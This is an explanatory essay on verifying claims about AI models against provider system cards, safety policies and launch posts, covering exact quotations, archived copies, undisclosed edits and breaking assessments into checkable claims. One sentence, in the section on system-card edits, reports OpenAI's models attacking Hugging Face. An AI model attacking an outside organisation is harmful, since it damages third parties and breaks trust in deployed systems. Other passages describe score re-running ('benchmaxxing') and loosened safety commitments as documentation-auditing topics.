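# Checking Claims About AI Models Against Provider Documents: Exact Quotations, Archived Copies and Later Edits

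## Provider documents and what it takes to check a claim against them

A provider document is any public text about an AI model from the company that makes or serves it. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish many kinds, including long reports on safety tests, announcements, policies, technical pages for developers and contract terms. Journalists, buyers, researchers and regulators use them as evidence because few people outside a company can see how it trained or tested a model.

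An assessment is an outsider's written judgement, based on that evidence, about a model or provider. It can be a score, a grade or a sentence in a report. A claim is one statement within an assessment, narrow enough for a passage to support or contradict. A claim's source passage is the exact words, table cell or figure it is based on.

### The kinds of document

Most of the evidence is in system cards, in which a provider describes a model and its safeguards and reports the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas of testing and runs past 200 pages. The model card is older and usually shorter. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues presented it at a 2019 conference as a structured note on a model's intended uses, test conditions and known limits. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025)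 date the first proposal for model cards to 2018 and credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole product and not in the model alone.

Providers use the names of these documents loosely. The AI Research Center (2026) points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered a product that routes requests among several models, while Anthropic's cards cover a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Google DeepMind publishes model cards, but it put its assessment of severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro in a separate report.

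Provider documents vary widely in length. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) counts one page for OpenAI's GPT-2 card of 2019, 60 for GPT-5, five for GPT-5.1, and more than 200 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Khuu and colleagues picked 74 claims out of the GPT-5 card by hand. Some were vague, and some made sense only alongside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate policy. Section headings vary too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names across the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them, so an assessor can't rely on a standard heading to find it.

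The other kinds are easier to describe:

- A safety policy sets out which dangers a provider tests for and what it promises to do when a model reaches a given level of danger.
- A launch post announces a model and summarises its results.
- A changelog is a dated list of changes, either to a model or to a document.
- API pages tell developers which model identifiers their software can call (API stands for application programming interface), and deprecation pages give the dates on which old identifiers stop working.
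- Terms of use, with the usage policies that go with them, set out what customers may do.

Providers often report the same finding in several documents, at different lengths. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic summarised its alignment assessment in a few lines, called the level of misaligned behaviour low, and referred readers to the system card for the rest. Anthropic (2026) also condenses its cards into summary tables on a Transparency Hub, and OpenAI published a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra alongside the full card. An assessor who quotes the short version may miss test conditions given only in the long one.

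The provider writes all of these texts, normally hosts them, and can change them at any time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page whose change log gained six entries in its first month. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, gives a single "Updated" date for most cards and doesn't note what changed. Some cards also refer readers to other cards for information. For known limitations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* only refers readers to the card for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so a claim about the newer model's limitations has to be checked against the older model's card.

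### Why outsiders depend on them

Most of the testing happens inside the companies. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outsiders often cannot repeat such work. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, reports that several of the strongest results cannot be independently reproduced. Some headline figures depend on internal test software, very large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. The Simula researchers compared system cards from three companies and found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

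Other publications then repeat the figures. Anthropic generally takes its numbers for rival models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, so part of its card depends on what other companies report. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* repeated scores of 100% and 42.4% from two tests of hacking skill. Formal ratings draw on the same material. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether each discloses a change log, a protocol for versioning and retiring models, and terms of use. They asked the companies for reports and, for six of the companies, gathered the information themselves.

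Governments rely on these documents too, and the provider decides when to publish them. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, but it had still not appeared a week later. Google DeepMind's index now lists 27 June 2025 as the date the card was updated, which doesn't establish when it was first published.

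### Four questions behind one footnote

A footnote with a link to a system card looks like a single piece of evidence. It runs together four questions:

- Did the provider publish these words?
- Were they in the version cited?
- Do they support the claim?
- Are they true of the model people use?

The examples here use an invented company, Norvale, and its model Norvale 3. Norvale writes in its system card: "Norvale 3 refused 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests in our single-message test." A buyer's guide contains the claim that Norvale 3 refused 98% of harmful requests in Norvale's single-message test, with a link to the card. The examples start from a case where all four answers are yes, then change one thing at a time.

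Suppose first that the link leads to an internal draft on a file-sharing site. The cited version contains the sentence, the sentence supports the claim, and the model does refuse at that rate. But Norvale cut the sentence before publication, so the guide attributes to the company a statement it never published. Providers also misattribute quotations. Anthropic removed one from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication because the words had come from a different model.

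Now suppose Norvale publishes the sentence on 2 March and drops it on 16 March while reorganising the card. The guide cites the version of 16 March. Norvale did publish the words, they support the claim and the rate has not changed, but a reader who follows the link will not find them. If neither the document nor its changelog mentions the change, it is an undisclosed edit. Content drift is the broader term for any change in what a working web address shows. Sometimes versions differ in the word that matters. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". An earlier copy from Anthropic, without the correction, has a different address.

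A quotation can fail to support a claim even when the provider's text hasn't changed. Suppose the guide's author shortens the claim to "Norvale 3 refuses 98% of harmful requests". The quotation is still authentic, true and in the cited version, but further down the card Norvale reports only 400 refusals in 500 longer conversations. Pooling the two tests gives 1,380 refusals out of 1,500, or 92%, and even that figure depends on how many cases of each kind Norvale chose to include.

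This gap between exact quotation and adequate support can be very large. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 222 synthetic medical questions and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but a second model judged only 37.1% of the claims to be fully supported by those quotations. Most of the rest had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. The model had therefore quoted too little of the available evidence for about three quarters of the claims that had fallen short. A human assessor who stops at the first matching sentence can also miss evidence elsewhere in the document.

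In the last variation, every check on the text succeeds. Norvale ran its test in February on a model snapshot, which is a fixed version with its own identifier. Customers reach the model through an alias, a name that the company can point to different snapshots. Since April, the alias has pointed to a snapshot that refuses 910 of the same 1,000 requests. The guide quotes the card correctly, but its readers still get the wrong idea of the product. The card's figure could also have been wrong from the start, if Norvale's scoring program counted evasive answers as refusals.

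Providers give some of the test conditions needed to judge this. OpenAI states that it ran Astra's tests on harmful requests without system-level safeguards, that it chose difficult cases, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Customers would probably see fewer errors than the published table shows. Anthropic notes throughout its card whether it tested Fable 5.1, which the public gets, or Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues, about the earlier Fable 5, that neither choice is ideal. A score without the safety filters describes a version the public cannot use, and a score with them may go out of date because Anthropic can retune the filters at any time.

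A published document cannot by itself show that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented. To check that claim, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks for identifiers from records of actual runs, which must match the versions of the model, its tools and its controls that are in force. If a required record is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", as distinct from "supported" or "contradicted". An outsider who has only the system card will often have to reach that verdict.

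### A minimal evidence record

Quote-level provenance is a record that links each claim to its source passage, in an identified copy of the document, captured at a stated time. Nine fields are enough for a minimal version:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the Norvale claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The one statement under test | Norvale 3 refused 98% of harmful requests in Norvale's single-message test |
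| Exact passage | The provider's words, table cell or figure, unaltered | "Norvale 3 refused 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests in our single-message test." |
| Anchor | Data for finding the passage again: its words, the words around it and its position | The sentence, its two neighbours, page 62 |
| Address | Where the provider served the document | Full address of the file on Norvale's site |
| Capture time | When the assessor saved the copy | 5 March 2026, 14:20 UTC |
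| Content hash | A short value computed from the file, which in practice changes if any part of the content changes | Hash of the saved file |
| Archived copy | A stored capture of the document as the provider served it at that time | The saved file and a second copy in a public archive |
| Model named | The model, snapshot and configuration in the provider's test | Norvale 3, February snapshot, safety filter on |
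| Reviewer's judgement | Whether the passage supports the claim, with reasons, name and date | Supported: 980 / 1,000 = 98%. Does not cover longer conversations |

The address, capture time, hash and archived copy help show whether Norvale published the words and in which version. Readers have to rely on the assessor's honesty about these records unless someone else can vouch for the date. A trusted timestamp provides third-party evidence that a given hash existed by a given time. The model field helps readers judge whether the words are true but can't settle it, because it records what Norvale tested, not what customers now receive.

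Zhao requires an auditor to settle the claim and the decision rule before reaching any verdict. Settling the claim first also helps with quotations, because an assessor who starts from a quotable sentence can easily distort the claim to fit it.

Some published assessments already come close to this standard. In the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the entry on how Anthropic acquires data includes a score, a quoted passage, an address and the scorer's reasoning, but no capture time, hash or archived copy. The entry on web crawling cites the Claude 4 system card at two different file addresses, and a reader cannot tell from the entry whether the two files contain the same text.

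Citing a whole document is much weaker than citing an exact quotation. The reader of a 200-page card has to guess which sentence the assessor meant, and if the provider later edits that sentence, the citation won't show the change. Quote-level provenance links an assessor's claim to a provider's words. It differs from the provenance marks on images, which are watermarks or signed metadata that record how someone made or altered a file.

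The record as it stands does not fit an absence claim, such as a statement in the buyer's guide that Norvale does not disclose refusal rates for languages other than English. No single quotation can prove such a claim, so the assessor has to record which documents they searched, in which copies, and what they looked for.

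## How provider documents change after publication

Providers can change a launch post or system card within hours of publishing it, and later readers usually see only the edited version. The fullest public record of such changes concerns OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune and found that OpenAI had changed several test results, some of them twice.

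### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

The first change came before the launch. OpenAI had sent Fortune and other outlets a draft under embargo, for them to read but not yet report. In the draft Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. In the live post it scored 99.99%. The rest happened over about 30 hours (times are US Eastern):

- **3 September, shortly after 2 pm:** OpenAI published the post, then took it down.
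- **2:23 pm:** A web archive saved its first copy, with a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra.
- **3:11 pm:** The archive saved a fifth copy, still with 4.2%.
- **3:32 pm:** OpenAI posted the link on X, but it led to an error message. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted it again at 3:50 pm, and some readers still got the error.
- **About 5 pm:** The page loaded normally for Fortune.
- **5:20 pm:** The archive saved a sixth copy, in which the hallucination rate was 2% and four other metrics had also changed.
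- **4 September, 8:12 pm:** Fortune published Forlini's article. By then OpenAI had put the hallucination rate back to 4.2%.

Forlini's times don't fully agree. She places the fifth copy about ten minutes before OpenAI's post on X, but the two times she gives are 21 minutes apart, and she puts one of the changed figures at 5:17 pm. The safest conclusion is that the new numbers appeared between 3:11 and 5:17.

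The main changes involved three models: Astra, OpenAI's previous model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | Model | First copy | Copy from about 5:20 pm | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
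| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version (hacking) | Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

A writer who quoted the 2% figure on the evening of the launch quoted it accurately, but the figure was online for 29 hours at most. Anyone who checked the quotation against the live page after that would think the writer had made a mistake. Comparisons between models changed too. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6 because OpenAI kept changing Fable's score, while Astra's stayed the same.

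Some of the edits helped rivals. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score from 56.6% to 58.1% and that of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. Doubling Sol's ExploitBench score did not make Astra look better either. OpenAI also raised Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%, a difference too small to matter when choosing a model.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It said it was reconsidering Sol's 11.5% because the result came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI first blamed the post's removal on a bug in its publishing system, then on an internet outage. Finally, it said that it couldn't disclose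 the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the test figures.

Noise of a few points could easily account for the change in the coding score. It is a poor explanation for Fable 5.1's mathematics score, which fell by almost ten points and then recovered about half of that. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards rather than running the tests itself, and a copied number should change only if someone picks a different source or configuration. Forlini reports no explanation from OpenAI for the mathematics figure. Astra's and Sol's hallucination rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and went back up together, so my best guess is that the test or its scoring changed, not either model.

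Outside researchers differed on how worrying this was. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford said that a company can quickly re-run evaluations under different conditions until the scores look better, a practice known as benchmaxxing. They also complained that the system card gives barely any detail on the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates, because the model version, its settings and the grading typically still change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies that revise a score to report what changed in the assessment.

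On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness (the set of tools a model can use during a test) affected Astra's reported score far more than OpenAI's edit did. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one, a difference of about 37 points. OpenAI's edit between the draft and the live post changed the reported score by 1.4 points.

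### Edits to system cards

OpenAI handled an edit to its GPT-5.5 system card more openly. The card's web page is dated 23 April 2026 and has a note that OpenAI updated the card on 24 April with more information about safeguards for offering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro through the API. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company pages, has saved the wording. The note doesn't include the old text or identify the new passages, so anyone who quoted the card on its first day needs their own copy of the original to check whether the quoted passage changed.

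ConductAtlas later misreported a change to the same page. It compared copies from 2 and 4 September 2026 and reported that OpenAI had removed a link to its post about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked that company in July. But the text ConductAtlas printed from the newer copy still contains the link. The description of GPT-5.5 had not changed either. In the short list of recent posts at the end of the page, a new post about Astra had replaced the oldest one, which was about data retention.

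In the original system card for GPT-4.5, dated 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". A frontier model is one at the leading edge of what AI can do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the line hours later, for unclear reasons. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article on the release, also noted that the line was missing from the updated card and linked to the original. The web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* has no update note.

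The deletion may have been a correction. In the same sentence, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest language model, and it then said the model performed below several of its reasoning models on most tests for severe risks. Whether GPT-4.5 counts as a frontier model depends on the definition. An assessor can still write that OpenAI described GPT-4.5 this way at launch, but only if the claim includes the date and cites the original card.

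### Changes to safety policies

Providers tend to revise safety policies in numbered versions with a changelog, but the changelog may leave things out. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on base models and also on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", meaning copies with extra training to bring out a dangerous skill.

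OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, contains no such general promise. OpenAI now commits to testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, and mentions fine-tuning as an example of what to do if it plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objected to the loss of the testing requirement for fine-tuned versions. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he said he was happy overall to see the update.

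Adler was right that the promise was gone, and the framework's 12-item change log doesn't include the removal. The closest item covers only OpenAI's added detail on how it brings out a model's capabilities. Two other explicit promises from 2023 are missing from both the new text and the log: to repeat the evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, and to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has listed yet. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the appendix as a change log because it was incomplete.

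OpenAI introduced the list in its change log with the words "Key changes include" and never claimed that the list was complete. But its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised a sharper focus and stronger requirements. Readers have to compare the full texts of the two versions to learn that a testing promise had become narrower, because neither the announcement nor the change log shows this.

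Anthropic keeps a more detailed record of its equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.2, the company promised to publish changes before they took effect and to record them in a change log. Anthropic also keeps a web page that links to every numbered version since September 2023, nine of them by July 2026. The page has dated summaries of the updates and, for some versions, a redline (a copy with the insertions and deletions marked). Some of the summaries openly describe loosened rules. According to the summary for version 3.4, Anthropic now has to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance.

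Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter measures at each higher level. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, argued that the company had abandoned the promise, since the version of the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4.

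A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, meaning the abilities that would require stricter safeguards. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show when a model was nearing a threshold, and that the current policy had none for ASL-4. A reader objected that Anthropic might not technically have broken the promise, because it had adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without deciding that Opus 4 needed them.

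Lovely then corrected part of the article. Anthropic hadn't explicitly mentioned the dropped commitment in the main version history, but had discussed it in a redline PDF linked from the same page. Anyone citing the case can accurately write that Anthropic's web summary left out the change, but not that Anthropic never disclosed it.

In the web summary for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic says that it has adopted a general commitment to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The changelog inside Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the same sentence, followed by one that the summary omits, in which the company says it has decided not to keep the commitment to define evaluations for the next level.

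People can disagree about how much a change matters even when the provider fully discloses it. About a week before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a summary, a changelog entry and a redline. A change to a footnote excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic described this change as minor, but a commenter on Lovely's article said the company had quietly weakened its security requirements.

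Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) was a complete rewrite. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and introduces safety goals that are public but not binding.

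In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher described the main change more bluntly, writing that Anthropic had dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Version 2.2 supports her account of the earlier commitment, since Anthropic said there that it would pause training in certain circumstances until the required security was in place. In its summary of version 3.1, the company says only that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

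The announcement of version 3.0 also describes the 2023 policy in softer terms than the original did. Anthropic writes that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and "hoped to develop them in more detail", but in 2023 it used the word "commit". A claim about what a provider once promised therefore needs a quotation from the version in force at the time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which goes back to 2023, helps readers find that version.

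### Sorting edits by kind and disclosure

Most edits to provider documents are of five kinds:

- A **correction** fixes something that was already wrong, as when Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in its card for Fable 5.
- A **new result** adds or replaces evidence, such as a repeated test or a fuller description of safeguards.
- A **rewording** changes how the provider puts a claim or a promise, and may or may not change its meaning.
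- A **withdrawal** removes a passage or takes down a whole document.
- A **move** puts the same text at a different address. OpenAI has the GPT-5 system card on a separate site for deployment safety, for example, so a missing page on the company's main site wouldn't prove that it had withdrawn the card.

Outsiders can't always tell a correction from a new test result. Astra's hallucination rate may have dropped from 4.2% to 2% because OpenAI corrected an error, which would mean the original figure was wrong. OpenAI may instead have run the test again, in which case both figures could be accurate under different conditions. The return to 4.2% makes it even harder to tell which happened.

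Disclosure is a separate matter, and a simple yes or no misses much of it. The cases differ in what a reader could learn from the provider:

| Edit | Likely kind | What the provider disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, insider footnote | Rewording that changed a requirement | Summary, changelog and redline |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1, ASL-4 commitment | Withdrawal of a promise | Changelog entry, but nothing in the web summary |
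| GPT-5.5 card, 24 April 2026 | New information | Date and subject, without the old text |
| Preparedness Framework, fine-tuned test versions | Rewording that narrowed a promise | A new version and a change log that omits this change |
| GPT-4.5 card, "not a frontier model" | Withdrawal of a sentence | No update note on the card's web page |
| Astra launch post, test scores | Corrections or new results | An explanation to Fortune; Forlini mentions no notice on the post |

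OpenAI openly published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, so it would be wrong to call the whole revision undisclosed. But the revision narrowed the promise on fine-tuned versions of models, and that change still counts as an undisclosed edit.

### Why an edit alone is not evidence of bad faith

An edit is weak evidence of dishonesty because honest companies edit too. Suppose Norvale, the invented company from the earlier examples, changes a score in its card during the first week. Before the change, an assessor thought there was a 10% chance that Norvale was manipulating its results. If every manipulating company makes such a change, and so do 90% of honest companies, the chance rises only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90), or about 11%. If only 10% of honest companies do, it rises to about 53%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but Chen's comments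 suggest that late changes to scores are common.

The direction of a set of edits can help show whether a company is fixing random mistakes. If it is, some of the fixes should make its own product look worse or its rivals look better, as some did in the Astra case. A long run of changes that all favoured the provider would be more suspicious, provided the assessor had counted every change and not just the striking ones. Even then, a company that looks harder for errors when its own score is disappointing could produce the same pattern without inventing any numbers.

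Stronger evidence of intent usually comes from sources other than a changed number on a web page, such as an insider's admission. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

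Treating every edit as an offence would also make a provider that leaves a known error in its card look better than one that fixes it. The fair complaint is usually that the provider didn't disclose the change, the earlier wording or the reason for the edit.

### How often web pages disappear or change

Larger studies of the web indicate how common these problems are, though none looked specifically at AI providers. In *When Online Content Disappears*, the Pew Research Center (2024) sampled just under a million pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of them were no longer accessible. The share was 38% for pages from 2013 and 8% for pages from 2023. Pew did not count pages whose text had changed.

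*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones et al., 2016) examined content drift, where a web page changes after an article links to it. The study covered links in scientific, technical and medical articles published between 1997 and 2012. For about 30% of the links, the researchers found an archived copy that matched the page as it was around the time the article came out. In more than 75% of those cases, the content on the live web had drifted from the archived copy.

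Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021) found a much lower drift rate among links in New York Times articles. About a quarter of the links to specific pages no longer worked. Human reviewers checked a sample of 4,500 links that still did, and judged that 13% had drifted significantly. The two drift rates are so far apart partly because Jones and colleagues used automatic measures of text similarity, while the reviewers in the later study decided whether a change was significant. An automatic comparison of the GPT-5.5 page would have registered drift in September 2026, when only the list of recent posts had changed.

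An assessor can't use any of these rates to estimate how likely a system card is to change. The samples cover many kinds of website, and some of the links were over a decade old when the researchers checked them. Provider documents may well be less likely to vanish, since large companies have reasons to keep them online, but more likely to change in their first few days. The Astra figures changed and changed back in just over a day, so a study comparing one early copy with one much later copy would have missed the 2% hallucination rate.

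## Turning an assessment into claims that a passage can settle

Suppose a buyer's guide includes the claim that Norvale "tests thoroughly for cyber risk". Nothing in Norvale's documents could prove or refute this, because it doesn't specify a model, a test or how much testing counts as thorough. The assessor has to break it into narrower claims before looking for quotations.

Zhao considers a claim about an AI agent auditable only if it specifies the policy and version it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it can't be audited. A claim about a provider document usually needs to specify only a model, a property, a value and a date.

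### Six claims from one sentence

Suppose Norvale released Norvale 3 on 2 March 2026. In the system card it reports that the model solved 26 of 40 hacking exercises in February, with up to ten attempts at each, and that an outside firm tested the model for five days before release. In version 2 of its safety policy, in force at the time, Norvale promised at least ten days of outside testing for every major model. The assessor could replace the sentence in the guide with six claims:

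| Claim | What can settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Norvale reports that it tested Norvale 3 on 40 hacking exercises in February 2026 | A quotation | Supported |
| 2. Norvale reports results for Norvale 3 in February 2026 that amount to 65% of those exercises solved, with up to ten attempts at each | A quotation and a division (26 / 40) | Supported |
| 3. Norvale reports that an outside firm tested Norvale 3 for five days before 2 March 2026 | A quotation | Supported |
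| 4. By Norvale's own account, the outside testing of Norvale 3 before 2 March 2026 lasted the ten days promised in version 2 of its policy | Two quotations, one from each document | Contradicted |
| 5. The 40 exercises of February 2026 were enough to show what a skilled attacker could do with Norvale 3 | A judgement | Open until the assessor sets a standard |
| 6. The snapshot that customers reached on 1 June 2026 solves at most 65% of the same exercises under the same conditions | A test of the model | Undecidable from the documents |

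The words "Norvale reports" matter because a quotation can settle what a company reported but not what happened. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes guidelines for people who rate claims split off from longer sentences. Under these guidelines, a good claim is specific enough to check, such as a figure for Tesla's revenue in a named quarter rather than "Tesla is very successful". It also keeps any cause, comparison, condition or attribution from the original sentence. Dropping "with up to ten attempts at each" from the second claim would break that rule.

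Each number needs its own claim, since one can be right while another is wrong. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) describes a checking system that splits a sentence about a company's revenue and net income into two claims, then compares each claim's value, unit and scale with the source. Those checks would catch a writer who changed 26 exercises to 26%. However, correct arithmetic proves little about the test itself. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026) points out that someone can verify a calculation without reproducing the experiment behind it.

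The fourth claim compares two documents, so it needs a passage from each. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) enforces this. Each record holds only one claim but can cite several source locations, and the system rejects any claim of a discrepancy that doesn't cite both sides.

The assessor has to choose a standard for the fifth claim, preferably before reading the results. If the 40 exercises were a random sample from a much larger set, the 95% confidence interval for Norvale 3's success rate on the whole set would be about 50% to 80%. That range may be precise enough for a firm choosing a chatbot but far too wide for one that runs a power grid. Competent reviewers can disagree about this, so the assessor needs to record the standard and the reasons as well as the verdict.

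The share of claims that passed is an unreliable summary because it depends on how the assessment is divided. Here three of six claims passed, or 50%. The first claim could easily be split into three: that Norvale tested the model, that it used 40 exercises, and that it did so in February. The score would then be five of eight, or 63%, on the same evidence.

Narrow claims also leave things out. Zhao rewrites a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" as a claim about emails with attachments sent in March under one version of one policy. The new claim could be true even if the original statement is false. The six claims about Norvale don't cover phishing or the safeguards against misuse, which the assessor should note. A fair replacement for the guide's sentence would be: "Norvale reports testing Norvale 3 on 40 hacking exercises and giving an outside firm five days with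 it, half the time its policy promised."

### Choosing between documents that disagree

Suppose Norvale wrote in its launch post that Norvale 3 solved 70% of the exercises, but reported 65% in the card. The assessor should first check whether both figures describe the same test. If Norvale allowed twenty attempts for the higher figure, both can be right and each needs its own claim. If the conditions match, the assessor has to prefer one document and could plausibly rank them in three ways.

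Ranking sources by authority puts formal documents first. This makes sense for promises, because a company is more likely to consider itself bound by its safety policy than by a blog post. It works less well for numbers, because formal documents can contain copied figures. Anthropic's cards, for example, copy figures for rival models, so OpenAI's own card is usually the better source for an OpenAI score.

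Ranking by date puts the newest text first. This is right when a provider has corrected a mistake, as Anthropic did when it changed "low" to "very low", but a newer figure can be worse than the one it replaced. A writer who always followed the latest version of the Astra launch post would have changed the hallucination rate they reported and then changed it back.

The third option is to prefer the passage that reports the measurement most directly, with the raw result, the number of test items and the conditions. Each summary or copy adds a chance of error, and a reader who has the raw result can redo the arithmetic.

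The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades nine AI companies on safety, gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in the results table but a C+ in the paragraph above it. Both passages are on the same page, so authority and date can't settle which is correct, but OpenAI's underlying score of 2.28 can. On the institute's scale, a C is worth 2.0 and a C+ 2.3, so rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+. But Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ rather than a B- (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 earned an F rather than a D- (0.7). The institute evidently awards a grade only when the score reaches its value, so OpenAI's correct grade is a C. The C+ may be left over from the previous edition, in which OpenAI received that grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports the C.

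For test results, the best default is therefore to prefer the source closest to the measurement, and to use the date to choose between versions of the same document. These defaults resolve the common conflicts as follows.

- **Launch post against system card:** use the card for results and test conditions. Prefer the post only if it is newer and the provider explains there that it has corrected the figure.
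- **System card against policy:** use the policy for what the provider promised and the card for what it reports doing. The Future of Life Institute makes the same separation in its Risk Assessment grades, which cover "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". If the two differ, as in the fourth Norvale claim, the difference is a finding and the assessor shouldn't resolve it by picking a winner.
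- **Old version against new:** use the version in force on the date in the claim. For a claim about the result itself, use the newer figure if the provider explains the correction, and otherwise quote both with their dates.

### An audit of 17 claims about compressed models

Deciding what counts as a claim is harder than it looks, even with written rules. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited published statements that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely. Singh asked whether the reported tests were large enough to support each statement, not whether it was true.

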